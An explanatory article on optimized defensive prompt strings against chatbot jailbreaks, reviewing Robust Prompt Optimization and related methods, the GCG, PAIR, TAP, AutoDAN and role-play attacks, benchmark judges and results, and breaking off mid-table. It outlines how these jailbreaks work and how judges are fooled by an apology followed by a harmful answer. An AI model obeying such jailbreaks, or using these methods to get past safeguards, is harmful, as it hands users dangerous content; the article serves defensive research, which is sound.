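# Defensive prompt suffixes optimized against jailbreaks

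## What is a defensive prompt string, and what is it meant to stop?

A defensive prompt string is a short piece of text that a chatbot's developer adds to every user message before the language model reads it. It is meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests when someone tries to trick it into answering them. Developers have long written these strings by hand. More recently, researchers have used programs that try many candidate strings on a model, measure how each one changes the model's answers, and keep the best, without changing the model itself.

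Three papers founded this line of work. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, computed a string of 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and placed it after the user's message as a defensive suffix. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, placed a string of 15 tokens before the message as a defensive prefix. Both strings look like gibberish. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, searched for a string in readable English instead.

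Take a harmless message. A user types:

> How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt?

With the suffix that Xiong and colleagues found for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, the model receives:

> How do I get a red wine stain out of a cotton shirt? Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question.

The user sees only the version without the sentence. The developer's software adds the sentence to every message because it is hard to tell beforehand which ones are harmful. The sentence does not mention safety, yet all six attacks that Xiong and colleagues replayed against this model succeeded less often when it was added.

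A language model produces its answer token by token. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole answer *y* to an input *x* is the product of these steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Any text in the input can shift these probabilities, including text that makes no sense to a person. A defensive string is useful if it makes an opening such as "I'm sorry" more probable after a harmful request without changing the answers to ordinary questions. Many chat models also receive a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer writes and the user cannot edit. Zhou and colleagues count their suffix as part of the system prompt, even though it comes after the user's words.

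Models learn to refuse through training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on chosen examples and on ratings of its answers, until it declines requests that it recognises as harmful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call this a model-level defence, because it changes the model, and distinguish it from system-level defences such as filters, which surround the model. The border is not sharp, since they count modifying the input as system-level but system prompts as model-level. A defensive string leaves the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, unchanged, so it can only draw on what the model has already learned.

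### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it would normally refuse. The tests of defensive strings use a fairly small set of jailbreaks.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes a string of tokens to put after the harmful request. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a change in the input would change the probability of a compliant answer, so it needs access to some model's weights. It is also slow. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for a single prompt. AutoDAN keeps the jailbreak readable. It starts from a handwritten template and uses a genetic algorithm, which swaps words and sentences between variants and builds new ones from those that score best. Mo and colleagues tested a different, gradient-based attack of the same name by Zhu and colleagues, so their AutoDAN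 figures cannot be compared with those in the other two papers.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses a second language model to write a jailbreak prompt and repeatedly revise it based on the target model's replies. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) does the same along several branches at once and drops the unpromising ones. The in-context attack (ICA) puts a few invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests before the real request.

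The oldest jailbreaks are written by hand and typically use a story in which the model has to play a character without scruples. Others disguise the request, for instance in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. Attackers hope that refusal training didn't cover harmful requests in that form.

How well these attacks work depends heavily on the model. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) ran four attacks on undefended models. The most popular role-play template from a jailbreak-sharing website succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna-13B, an older open model with little safety training, and on none with Llama-2-7B. GCG succeeded on 80% and 3%, respectively. Llama-2 still needed a defence, because an attack that combined a handwritten template with a random search over suffixes succeeded on 90% of requests. Zhou and colleagues report full robustness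 for Llama-2, but they did not test against that attack.

### Requests and judges

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains an answer that counts as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where the xᵢ are N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one of them, y is the harmful behaviour in question, and c is the judge: a rule or a model that returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The number therefore depends on which requests go in and on what serves as c.

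Most requests come from three sets. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues published with GCG, is a set of short harmful instructions. Xiong and colleagues used 100 of them for most of their tests. Many AdvBench requests are not very demanding. A HarmBench author searched Google for ten minutes with a sample of 20 and found answers to half.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic to detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Eighteen of the harmful requests come from AdvBench, which also supplied the 25 requests that Zhou and colleagues used to optimize their suffix. They drew these from AdvBench's training portion to keep the overlap small, but the two sets are still closely related.

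HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only. These 400 consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a specific context, such as a profile of the person a manipulative email should target. Attacks succeeded considerably more often on the contextual requests.

Judges vary even more than request sets. The crudest one searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without them as a successful attack. Xiong and colleagues used it for their main results, though their appendix states the rule backwards, presumably by mistake, and treats refusal phrases as signs of a jailbreak. Mo and colleagues used it for GCG, AutoDAN and ICA but switched to GPT-4 for PAIR and TAP, where they counted only a rating of 10 out of 10 as a success. Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety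 classifier from Meta, for their JailbreakBench results.

Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three human experts on 300 pairs of prompt and answer:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
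| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

So two of the three founding papers relied on the weakest judge in the table, and the third, by Zhou and colleagues, used Llama Guard, which missed most of the harmful answers. If Llama Guard missed the same share in their tests, the true success rates would be at least double the low ones they reported. It is unclear whether it did, because they report 50% for PAIR against undefended GPT-4, while Chao and colleagues found only 34% using Llama-3-70B, which appears stricter.

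Phrase matching is especially unreliable for judging a defence that is an optimized string. The search favours strings that make a refusal phrase more probable, and the judge then checks for refusal phrases, so it would count a model that apologised and then answered anyway as safe. Mazeika and colleagues include this case in their screening test for judges, and many judges from earlier work did badly on the test as a whole.

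Using a chat model as the judge instead of a phrase list does not remove the problem. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested three chat models as judges on 596 human-labelled answers, and they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Adding a single refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer flipped their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases. HarmBench's own classifier was largely unaffected by such tricks but flagged too many answers as harmful. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes that classifier as about as close to human judgement as GPT-4, which the table above does not support. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that a new attack with a higher ASR may be better only at fooling the judge, not at extracting harmful answers.

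Mazeika and colleagues found that, with phrase-matching judges, the ASR can change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model may generate. They fixed this limit at 512 tokens, while the JailbreakBench default is 150. ASRs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and the safest comparisons are between a defended and an undefended model within the same experiment.

### What a small test can show

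Testing on a small set of requests also adds sampling error. An attack with a true success rate of p fails on all of 100 requests with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls below 2.5% only when p exceeds about 3.6%. At the usual 95% confidence, then, 0 successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%, and 6 in 100 with a rate from about 2% to 13%.

Zhou and colleagues' main results on JailbreakBench are attack success rates of 0% for Llama-2 and 6% for GPT-4. The drop for GPT-4 is far larger than chance could explain, since PAIR succeeded on 50 of the 100 requests without the suffix. The evidence for Llama-2 is weak, because even the best of the three attacks succeeded on only 4 requests without the suffix. Attacks on those four requests all failed with the suffix, but if the suffix did nothing and each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same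 way one time in eight.

Xiong and colleagues tested PAIR and TAP on only 50 requests. Against Llama-2, each attack succeeded twice, a 4% success rate with a confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. With the 400 text requests of HarmBench, a measured rate of 6% would have a narrower interval, between 4% and 9%. These intervals assume that the requests are a random sample of everything an attacker might ask, which they are not, and they don't account for the judge's mistakes.

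### Who knows what

Researchers prepare a static attack against the undefended model, then replay it once the defence is in place. They prepare an adaptive attack against the defended model. In the adaptive version of GCG that Xiong and colleagues used, for example, the defensive string stays fixed at the end of the prompt while the attacker's program searches for an adversarial suffix that works despite it. Xiong and colleagues left Base64 out of this test because it only encodes the request, which leaves nothing to adapt.

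Static tests take little compute and are easy to reproduce, but Chao and colleagues point out that they give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. An attacker who can adapt to the defence can still use the old prompts. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones against the strings from both Xiong and colleagues and Mo and colleagues.

The papers also assume different attackers. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker try any jailbreak until one succeeds, limited only by the maximum input length and the parts of the input that users cannot change, such as the system prompt. An average ASR over several attacks understates how often such an attacker would succeed. The suffix in the wine-stain example has an average ASR of 3.8% over six static attacks, but AutoDAN alone reached 10%, and an attacker free to choose among them would do at least that well.

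Mo and colleagues regard robustness against a fully informed attacker as an ideal and aim for less. In their grey-box setting the defender computes the string with the weights of the protected model, and the attacker does not know the defence. In their black-box setting the defender lacks the weights too and has to compute the string on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the protected one. (Elsewhere "black-box" usually describes an attacker who can only send messages and read the replies.)

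The suffix may be hard to keep secret. Zhou and colleagues observed that models sometimes mentioned it in their answers, mostly when the user's message was short.

### Handwritten reminders

People wrote defensive strings by hand before anyone optimized them. One version of Self-Reminder (Xie et al., 2023) is a single sentence telling the model to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. Goal Prioritization (Zhang et al., 2023) is much longer. It tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, then gives two worked examples, a harmless question with a full answer and a harmful one with a refusal. In both examples, a line of reasoning about whether the query is safe comes before the response.

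Such texts take almost no effort to produce, but the writer has to guess what a given model will respond to. In tests by Mo and colleagues, a handwritten reminder cut the average ASR on Llama-2-7B from 32.6% to 1.4% but had no effect on Vicuna-7B. The Vicuna figures are somewhat suspect because they match the undefended ones exactly for all five attacks, which would be surprising for a text that changes every input. Mo and colleagues call this reminder Self-Reminder, but it is word for word the opening of the text that Xiong and colleagues list as Goal Prioritization, so the two papers' "Self-Reminder" results describe different defences.

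An optimized string is chosen by measurement instead of an author's guess, but it can still look similar to one written by hand. One of the suffixes that Xiong and colleagues' search found is close to a paraphrase of Self-Reminder. Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), a related method, tunes continuous vectors instead of words. Because these vectors are not text, nobody can paste them into another company's model.

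## How does a computer search for a useful string of tokens?

A search program needs a score by which to compare strings. The attack success rate is a poor choice, because the program would have to generate and judge full answers for every candidate, and changing one token often wouldn't flip a single verdict. Zhou and colleagues and Mo and colleagues use the safe loss instead:

L_safe(s) = −log p(r | x, s)

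Here x is the user's message, including any jailbreak, s is the defensive string, and r is a refusal chosen in advance, such as "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request." The loss can be computed by running the model once over all three, without generating an answer. It is about 0.1 if the model assigns the refusal a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the probability is 1%. Both teams add up the losses over 25 harmful requests, so that the search favours a string that works on all of them.

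The attacker's formula is the same, with a different target. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They lower the adversarial loss of an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. For the defence, Mo and colleagues give the bare harmful requests to the surrogate model and use its answers as the target refusals. This only works if the model refuses the bare requests, and they describe no check for that.

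### Why gradient descent does not work on text

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. These small steps are possible because a weight can take any value. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because their numbering is arbitrary and there is nothing between token 500 and token 501.

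A program can instead adjust continuous vectors, as DRO does, but replacing each vector with a real token afterwards may undo the gain. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with PEZ and GBDA, two methods that use continuous stand-ins for tokens. GCG got Vicuna to produce the exact target string in 88 of 100 cases, while the other two methods did not succeed in any.

A computer can't try every possible string. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁰, strings of 20 tokens. Even testing every one-token change to a single 20-token string would involve about 640,000 candidates, and 16 million runs of the model if each candidate were tested on 25 requests.

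### One step of the search

Greedy coordinate search uses the gradient only to decide which changes are worth testing. Each token enters the model as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The gradient gives a slope for each of these places. If gᵢ(t) is the slope for token t at position i of the string, then replacing token a with token b changes the loss by approximately

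ΔL ≈ gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

A single forward and backward pass through the model yields this estimate for all 640,000 swaps on one request. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. Add up the gradients over all requests.
2. At each position of the string, shortlist the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. Draw B of these swaps at random. Each gives a candidate that differs from the current string in one token.
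4. Compute the exact safe loss of every candidate.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again from there.

Suppose the current string is "lamp seven oddly" and its loss on a single request is 2.00, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 14%. With k = 2, the shortlist has six swaps, and with B = 4, the program tests four of them. All the numbers are invented.

| Swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
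|---|---|---|
| oddly → sorry | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| lamp → safe | 1.10 | 1.60 |
| seven → legal | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| lamp → rule | 1.50 | not drawn |
| oddly → :: | 1.60 | 1.90 |
| seven → ] | 1.70 | not drawn |

If the program relied on the gradient alone, it would pick "sorry" and make the string worse. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, but replacing a token is a large change, so the gradient may predict its effect poorly. Once the program has the exact losses, it keeps "lamp legal oddly", which raises the refusal probability to 33%. It then has to compute new gradients, because adding "legal" may have altered the effect of changing "lamp" or "oddly".

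If all four candidates had come out above 2.00, a program that accepts only swaps that improve the loss would have kept the old string. *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) used this version of the search. The algorithms that Zou, Zhou, Mo and their colleagues printed in their papers always take the best candidate in the batch, even if it is worse than the current string. This might occasionally help the search out of a dead end, but the loss can also go up from one step to the next.

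### From fooling classifiers to defending chatbots

The gradient estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a method for fooling text classifiers with as few changes as possible. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). HotFlip ranked changes by the estimate alone.

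Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed *AutoPrompt* to find out what a language model had already learned, without training it further. To test whether RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, could recognise the sentiment of film reviews, they added a few "trigger" tokens and a blank after each review and looked at which words the model gave a high probability there. AutoPrompt shortlists tokens by gradient and then computes the exact probabilities, as in the steps above. The best triggers it found for RoBERTa were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". With them, the model classified 91% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85% for the handwritten "this movie was".

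AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG reached the exact target in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%, though Zou and colleagues call the change seemingly minor.

Robust Prompt Optimization and Prompt Adversarial Tuning use GCG's search but replace the compliant target response with a refusal. They also add jailbreaks to the requests during the search, so the string has to make the model refuse even when a jailbreak is present. In one respect this is closer to AutoPrompt than to GCG, because the string only has to elicit something the model can already do.

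### The real numbers

| | Zhou and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the string | 20 | 15 |
| Shortlist per position (k) | 256 | 256 |
| Shortlisted single swaps | 5,120 | 3,840 |
| Swaps tested per step (B) | 64 | 512 |
| Share tested | 1.25% | 13% |
| Steps | 500 | 100 |
| Candidates tested in total | 32,000 | 51,200 |

The program tries only 64 of the 5,120 swaps on its shortlist at each step, so it misses the best one in about 99 of 100 steps. But there is about a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 is among the best 5% of the shortlist, which may be why such a small sample is enough.

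Zhou and colleagues needed a few hours on one data-centre GPU to compute their suffix, and report that it took about one-eighth as much computation as a GCG suffix. They attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse. A simpler explanation is that GCG tested eight times as many candidates per step in their experiments (512 against 64), with both methods running for 500 steps. A smaller batch may have been enough because the model already tends to refuse, but they don't report a run that would show this.

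### Why the result is usually gibberish

The safe loss doesn't reward grammar or meaning. A shortlist of 256 tokens may include word fragments, punctuation and pieces of code, and the program takes whichever token gives the lowest loss. Readable strings are a tiny fraction of all strings, so the search is unlikely to end on one. When someone asked a chatbot protected by Zhou and colleagues' suffix why cats rub against people's legs, the chatbot explained the behaviour but added that the latter part of the message seemed to contain a typographical error.

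The output is sometimes recognizably related to the task. For the relation between an athlete and his position, AutoPrompt found "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which is ungrammatical but clearly about sport. Shin and colleagues still list the lack of interpretability as a limitation.

A program can restrict the search to readable text, but it then finds fewer strings that work. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to whole words and required each replacement to keep the meaning and the part of speech, they fooled their classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation* (2025) lists unreadable triggers and heavy computation as the weaknesses of the early gradient-based approach, and describes a later shift to gradient-free methods, some of which use a language model to write the prompts. Xiong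 and colleagues also avoid gradients by using a genetic search over sentences.

### Why it may not be the best string

The search considers only single swaps at each step, so it can miss an improvement that requires two. In the toy example, suppose every one-token change to "lamp legal oddly" raises the loss above 1.10, but replacing both "lamp" and "oddly" would lower it to 0.40. To reach that better string, the program would have to accept a worse one first and then happen to draw the right second swap.

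Ebrahimi and colleagues ran into this problem with HotFlip. They got better results from a beam search, which pursues several partly changed texts at once, than from a greedy search, which keeps only one. Shin and colleagues blame the greedy search for making AutoPrompt "sometimes brittle". As a precaution, they scored the prompts on separate data after every step and returned the best one from the run. The printed algorithms for both defences return the last string instead.

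A defender needs only a string that is good enough, not the best possible one. But because the search involves random draws, two runs with the same settings can end on different strings, and some may protect much better than others. Zhou and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of evaluation, so if a string performs poorly, it is hard to tell whether the approach has reached its limit or the run was unlucky.

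### A refusal at the start is not a safe answer

Even a perfect search would only find the string with the lowest safe loss, and the safe loss covers only the words of the chosen refusal. The probability of a complete answer splits into two factors:

p(opening, rest | x, s) = p(opening | x, s) · p(rest | x, s, opening)

If the target is just an opening, the search optimizes only the first factor, the probability of that opening. For example, if the model begins with "I'm sorry" 98% of the time but goes on to answer the harmful request in 5% of those cases, about 4.9% of all answers are harmful despite the apology. Raising the 98% to 99% would halve the safe loss without changing the 5%.

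Zou and colleagues reason that once "Sure, here is" is a model's most likely opening, the model will probably continue with the harmful content. Defenders target an apology because they expect a refusal to follow it in the same way. This is plausible, since apologies in training data are mostly followed by refusals, but a defence has to be more reliable than an attack. An attack that fails 5% of the time is still excellent, but a defence with the same failure rate will eventually let through an attacker who can keep trying.

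A longer target covers more of the answer but ties the score to one wording. The model can refuse in many ways, and if the target were "I am sorry, I cannot fulfill this request," then "I can't help with that" would count as a failure.

The loss also doesn't measure why the model refuses. Zou and colleagues noticed that an attack targeting only the first word could succeed with a suffix like "Nevermind, tell me a joke", which makes "Sure" more likely by cancelling the original request. To prevent this, they made the target response repeat the request. Similarly, a defensive string that made the model refuse everything would have a very low safe loss on harmful requests. Mo and colleagues add harmless questions to the search for this reason. Zhou and colleagues do not, although they report that their suffix caused no unnecessary refusals.

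In practice, an answer's opening doesn't always match its content. When Zhou and colleagues let PAIR adapt to their suffix, it obtained some answers that sounded compliant but contained nothing harmful. In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, the defended chatbot begins by objecting to a request for a podcast full of medical misinformation, then offers to help write a more responsible version. Neither case is dangerous, but an apology followed by the harmful answer would be, and phrase matching can't detect it. Mo and colleagues' list of refusal phrases resembles the one in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) and includes "As an" and "Hello", so a fully compliant answer that began with "Hello" would count as a refusal.

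The results for PAIR and TAP are more informative because GPT-4 judged them. On Vicuna-7B, the prefix reduced PAIR's success rate from 79% to 1% and TAP's from 55% to 2%. If the model had often apologised and then complied in full, GPT-4 should have caught at least some of those cases, despite the weaknesses of chat models as judges.

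## How does Robust Prompt Optimization train against several jailbreaks?

A suffix optimized against one jailbreak may do nothing against another. Zhou and colleagues' method, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), therefore produces new jailbreaks while the suffix is still changing and optimizes the suffix against whichever jailbreak works best at that point.

### The nested objective

Let x be a harmful request and A(x) the set of all versions of it that an attacker could send. The attacker looks for the version that makes a compliant answer c most probable while the suffix s is in place:

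x̃(s) = argmin over x′ in A(x) of [−log p(c | x′, s)]

Here "argmin" means the choice that gives the lowest value. The defender looks for the suffix that makes a refusal r most probable after that version:

s* = argmin over s of [−log p(r | x̃(s), s)]

The first bracket is the adversarial loss and the second is the safe loss. The attack x̃(s) depends on the suffix, so the best attack may change whenever the suffix does. An exact search would have to find the best attack against every candidate suffix before scoring that suffix. This would take far too long, so the program updates the attacks only occasionally.

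The model for this objective is adversarial training, a method from image recognition. An attacker changes an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, and the developer trains the classifier on the altered images:

min over θ, max over x′ in A(x), of loss(θ, x′, y)

The model's weights are θ and the correct label is y. RPO changes the defensive suffix s and leaves θ alone. Zhou and colleagues chose this because generating GCG suffixes takes so much computation that training a model on them is difficult, and because leaving the weights alone reduces the risk of changing the model's other behavior.

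A(x) is also much larger for text. An altered image usually has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreak can be any text that fits into the input. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless suggest that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than altered images. In an early version of the paper, they argued that the discrete tokens of text restrict attackers to a manageable level. This is true of gradient-based attacks like GCG, but discrete tokens hardly restrict someone who writes a role-play story.

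Zhou and colleagues call their objective minimax, which is not quite right. In a minimax problem, both sides care about the same number, and one side raises it while the other lowers it. In RPO, each side lowers its own loss. The probabilities of one particular compliant answer and one particular refusal don't have to add up to 100%, so the attack with the lowest adversarial loss may not be the one with the highest safe loss. Here is an example with invented numbers:

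| Jailbreak | Probability of c | Probability of r | Adversarial loss | Safe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| B | 20% | 5% | 1.61 | 3.00 |

RPO would select A, although a refusal is already fairly likely after A. A true minimax attacker would select B. After B, the model gives some other answer 75% of the time, and many of those answers could be harmful without beginning like c.

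This could easily happen with the handwritten jailbreak that Zhou and colleagues used, a role-play template called AIM ("Always Intelligent and Machiavellian") that instructs the model to begin every answer with "AIM:". If c begins with "Sure, here is", the adversarial loss may be high even when the template works, and the program would underrate it. But an attacker using GCG minimizes the adversarial loss, so selecting by it is a reasonable way to imitate that attacker.

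### The algorithm

Zhou and colleagues ran the search on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and three attacks: GCG, PAIR and AIM. It works like this:

1. Add the current suffix to each request.
2. At every 50th step, apply each of the three attacks to each request and compute the adversarial loss. For each request, keep the attack with the lowest loss.
3. Replace one of the suffix's 20 tokens by greedy coordinate search, as described above, using the total safe loss over all 25 jailbroken requests.
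4. Go back to step 1, for 500 steps in total.

Step 2 is the new part. The program selects an attack for each request separately, so the same suffix may have to withstand a GCG string on one request and a PAIR prompt on another. Zhou and colleagues expect this to keep the suffix from overfitting, that is, from working only against one particular jailbreak.

At each selection, the program generates new GCG and PAIR jailbreaks with the current suffix in place. The AIM template stays the same except for the request inside it. The program then updates the suffix dozens of times without changing any of the jailbreaks, so just before the next selection it is optimizing against attacks made for a rather different suffix.

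Read literally, the printed algorithm applies each newly selected jailbreak to a request that already contains the previous one, so the request would accumulate jailbreaks after several selections. The actual program presumably starts again from the plain request each time.

In use, the finished suffix comes after any jailbreak in the user's message, and the attacker can't remove it or add anything after it.

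### How strong is the attacker in the loop?

A rough calculation suggests that the attacks used in the search were far from the worst-case attacks that Zhou and colleagues say their method optimizes against. With 500 steps and a selection every 50, the search makes about ten selections. Each covers 25 requests, for a total of about 250 GCG runs. At the 20 minutes per run that Mazeika and colleagues measured, GCG alone would take about 83 hours, but Zhou and colleagues completed the whole search in a few hours on a single A100 GPU.

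The GCG runs in the loop must therefore have been much shorter than those in the tests, where GCG ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. This fits the paper's description of a program that stops an attack as soon as the attack breaks the suffix or uses up a fixed compute budget. Running PAIR at its test settings would also have taken a lot of compute, since they allow 30 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, or up to 90 prompts per request and 22,500 over ten selections.

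Because the optimization loop uses a weaker attacker, the selected jailbreak is only the strongest of three attempts on a limited budget, not the strongest one in A(x). The suffix can still be useful, and stopping early is sensible if the attack has already succeeded. Under Zhou and colleagues' theorems, protection can get worse when the later attacker is stronger than the one in the search.

### Results on JailbreakBench

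Zhou and colleagues tested the finished suffix on JailbreakBench's 100 requests, using the jailbreak prompts that the benchmark provides. The attacks are the same three as in the search, so this test measures whether the suffix works on new requests, and says little about new kinds of attack. (They also tested unfamiliar attacks from HarmBench, where the gains were much smaller.)

They compared RPO with several existing defences:

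- SmoothLLM makes several copies of the message, changes random characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's answers.
- A perplexity filter blocks messages that a language model finds very improbable.
- Rephrasing has a language model rewrite the message before the chatbot answers it.

In six of the twelve combinations of attack and model, the undefended success rate was already 4% or lower. These include all three attacks on Llama-2. RPO brought all six to 0%, or left them there, but there was little to gain. The other six are more informative:

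| Defence | PAIR, Vicuna-13B | PAIR, GPT-3.5 | PAIR, GPT-4 | GCG, Vicuna-13B | GCG, GPT-3.5 | AIM, Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 50% | 58% | 34% | 79% |
| SmoothLLM | 47% | 12% | 25% | 1% | 1% | 64% |
| Perplexity filter | 81% | 15% | 43% | 1% | 1% | 79% |
| Rephrasing | 25% | 22% | 35% | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| RPO | 16% | 6% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The PAIR results are the strongest evidence for RPO. PAIR generates readable prompts that mostly pass a perplexity filter, but on every model its success rate was lower with RPO than with any other defence in the table. The GPT-4 result is especially notable because Zhou and colleagues computed the suffix on Llama-2, a much smaller model from another company.

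On Vicuna, though, RPO beat the best alternative, rephrasing, by only 9 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues stress its 31-point lead over SmoothLLM, a weaker competitor there, which makes RPO's advantage look larger. On GPT-4, SmoothLLM was the closest competitor, 19 points behind.

The perplexity filter barely affected PAIR on Vicuna, yet it seems to have reduced PAIR's success on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 15%. A filter either blocks a message or passes it on unchanged, so it is hard to see why it would block most of the readable prompts for one model and almost none for another. Perhaps most of the GPT-3.5 prompts would have failed on a second attempt even without a defence, because the model's answers vary or because OpenAI had updated it in the meantime. If so, RPO's 6% should be compared with roughly 15%, not 76%. On GPT-4 the filter changed PAIR's success by only 7 points, so this explanation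 would account for little of RPO's effect there.

With RPO, no GCG attacks succeeded on any of the four models. The perplexity filter, which needs no search, did almost as well, letting through at most 1% on any model. GCG strings are easy to detect because they are gibberish, so stopping them with a suffix mainly saves the developer from adding a separate filter.

On Vicuna, RPO only lowered AIM's success rate from 79% to 70%, a difference that could be chance. Rephrasing lowered it to 15%, which Zhou and colleagues call surprisingly good. Rephrasing may remove many of the template's detailed instructions, such as the rule never to refuse, while a suffix leaves them all in place.

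This one weakness matters a lot because Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker can try one jailbreak after another. On Vicuna, such an attacker would succeed on at least 70% of the requests with RPO. With rephrasing, the attacker would succeed on at most 44% using these prompts, which is the sum of the three success rates and assumes that no two attacks worked on the same request. Rephrasing therefore protected Vicuna better than RPO did. On GPT-4, RPO was better, holding the attacker to 6% because GCG and AIM never succeeded, while rephrasing let through at least 35%.

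All four models date from 2023, and two of them, Vicuna and Llama-2, were small even then, so the table shows the suffix's effect only on chatbots of that generation.

### The early versions of the paper

The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and its final abstract highlights the JailbreakBench results. The early versions reported different experiments and settings, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those in the final version.

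| | Early versions | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Main model for the search | Starling-7B | Llama-2-7B |
| Attacks in the search | GCG and three handwritten prompts | GCG, PAIR and AIM |
| Swaps tested per step | 256 | 64 |
| Steps between selections | 10 | 50 |
| Test requests | 50 from AdvBench | JailbreakBench and HarmBench |
| Judge | People | The benchmarks' automated judges |

Starling-7B is an open model whose developers trained it on ratings of its answers but did not harden it against most jailbreaks. The suffix cut GCG's success rate on this model from 86% to 4%, and those of two role-play prompts from 84% and 96% to 0%. A prompt full of rules, such as never apologising and starting with a given line, still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 98%.

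Zhou and colleagues then tried 20 more jailbreaks, mostly popular ones from a jailbreak-sharing website. With the optimized suffix, the average success rate fell from 84% to 8.66%, compared with 65% for the handwritten Goal Prioritization text. They call these jailbreaks unseen, which is a little generous because they had GPT-4 rephrase any that matched one from the search and counted the result as new.

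The early abstracts also state that RPO reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4 from 92% to 6%. The attack was GUARD, which uses a language model to refine role-play stories and which two of the three RPO authors had helped to develop. According to the results table, the suffix alone reduced GUARD's success rate only to 20%. The 6% came from combining the suffix with worked examples in the prompt, a separate defence. The final abstract also gives 6% for GPT-4, but that figure is for a different attack, PAIR, tested on JailbreakBench with the suffix alone.

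### Why did the role-play template still work?

The final suffix did little against AIM on Vicuna, even though AIM was one of the three attacks in the search, probably because the program rarely selected it. The program ran on Llama-2, where AIM never succeeded even without a defence. GCG and PAIR sometimes did succeed, and the program generated them afresh to suit the current suffix, so they would usually have had a lower adversarial loss than AIM and been selected instead. Even when the program did select AIM, Llama-2 was probably already close to refusing, so there was little safe loss to reduce.

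If this is right, a model that already resists a jailbreak is a poor choice for optimizing a suffix against it. The early experiments fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues applied the suffix optimized on Starling-7B, which had been very vulnerable to role-play, to Vicuna-7B. It reduced the success rates of the two role-play prompts from 28% to 8% and from 60% to 24%. The comparison is loose because the prompts were different and this Vicuna model was smaller, but the result shows that 20 added tokens can weaken role-play jailbreaks on a model of this kind.

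They also optimized a suffix on Llama-2 itself, with the same four jailbreaks. It should have had a home advantage there, but it did no better than the one from Starling:

| Suffix, tested on Llama-2-7B | Prompt full of rules | First role-play prompt | Second role-play prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 20% |
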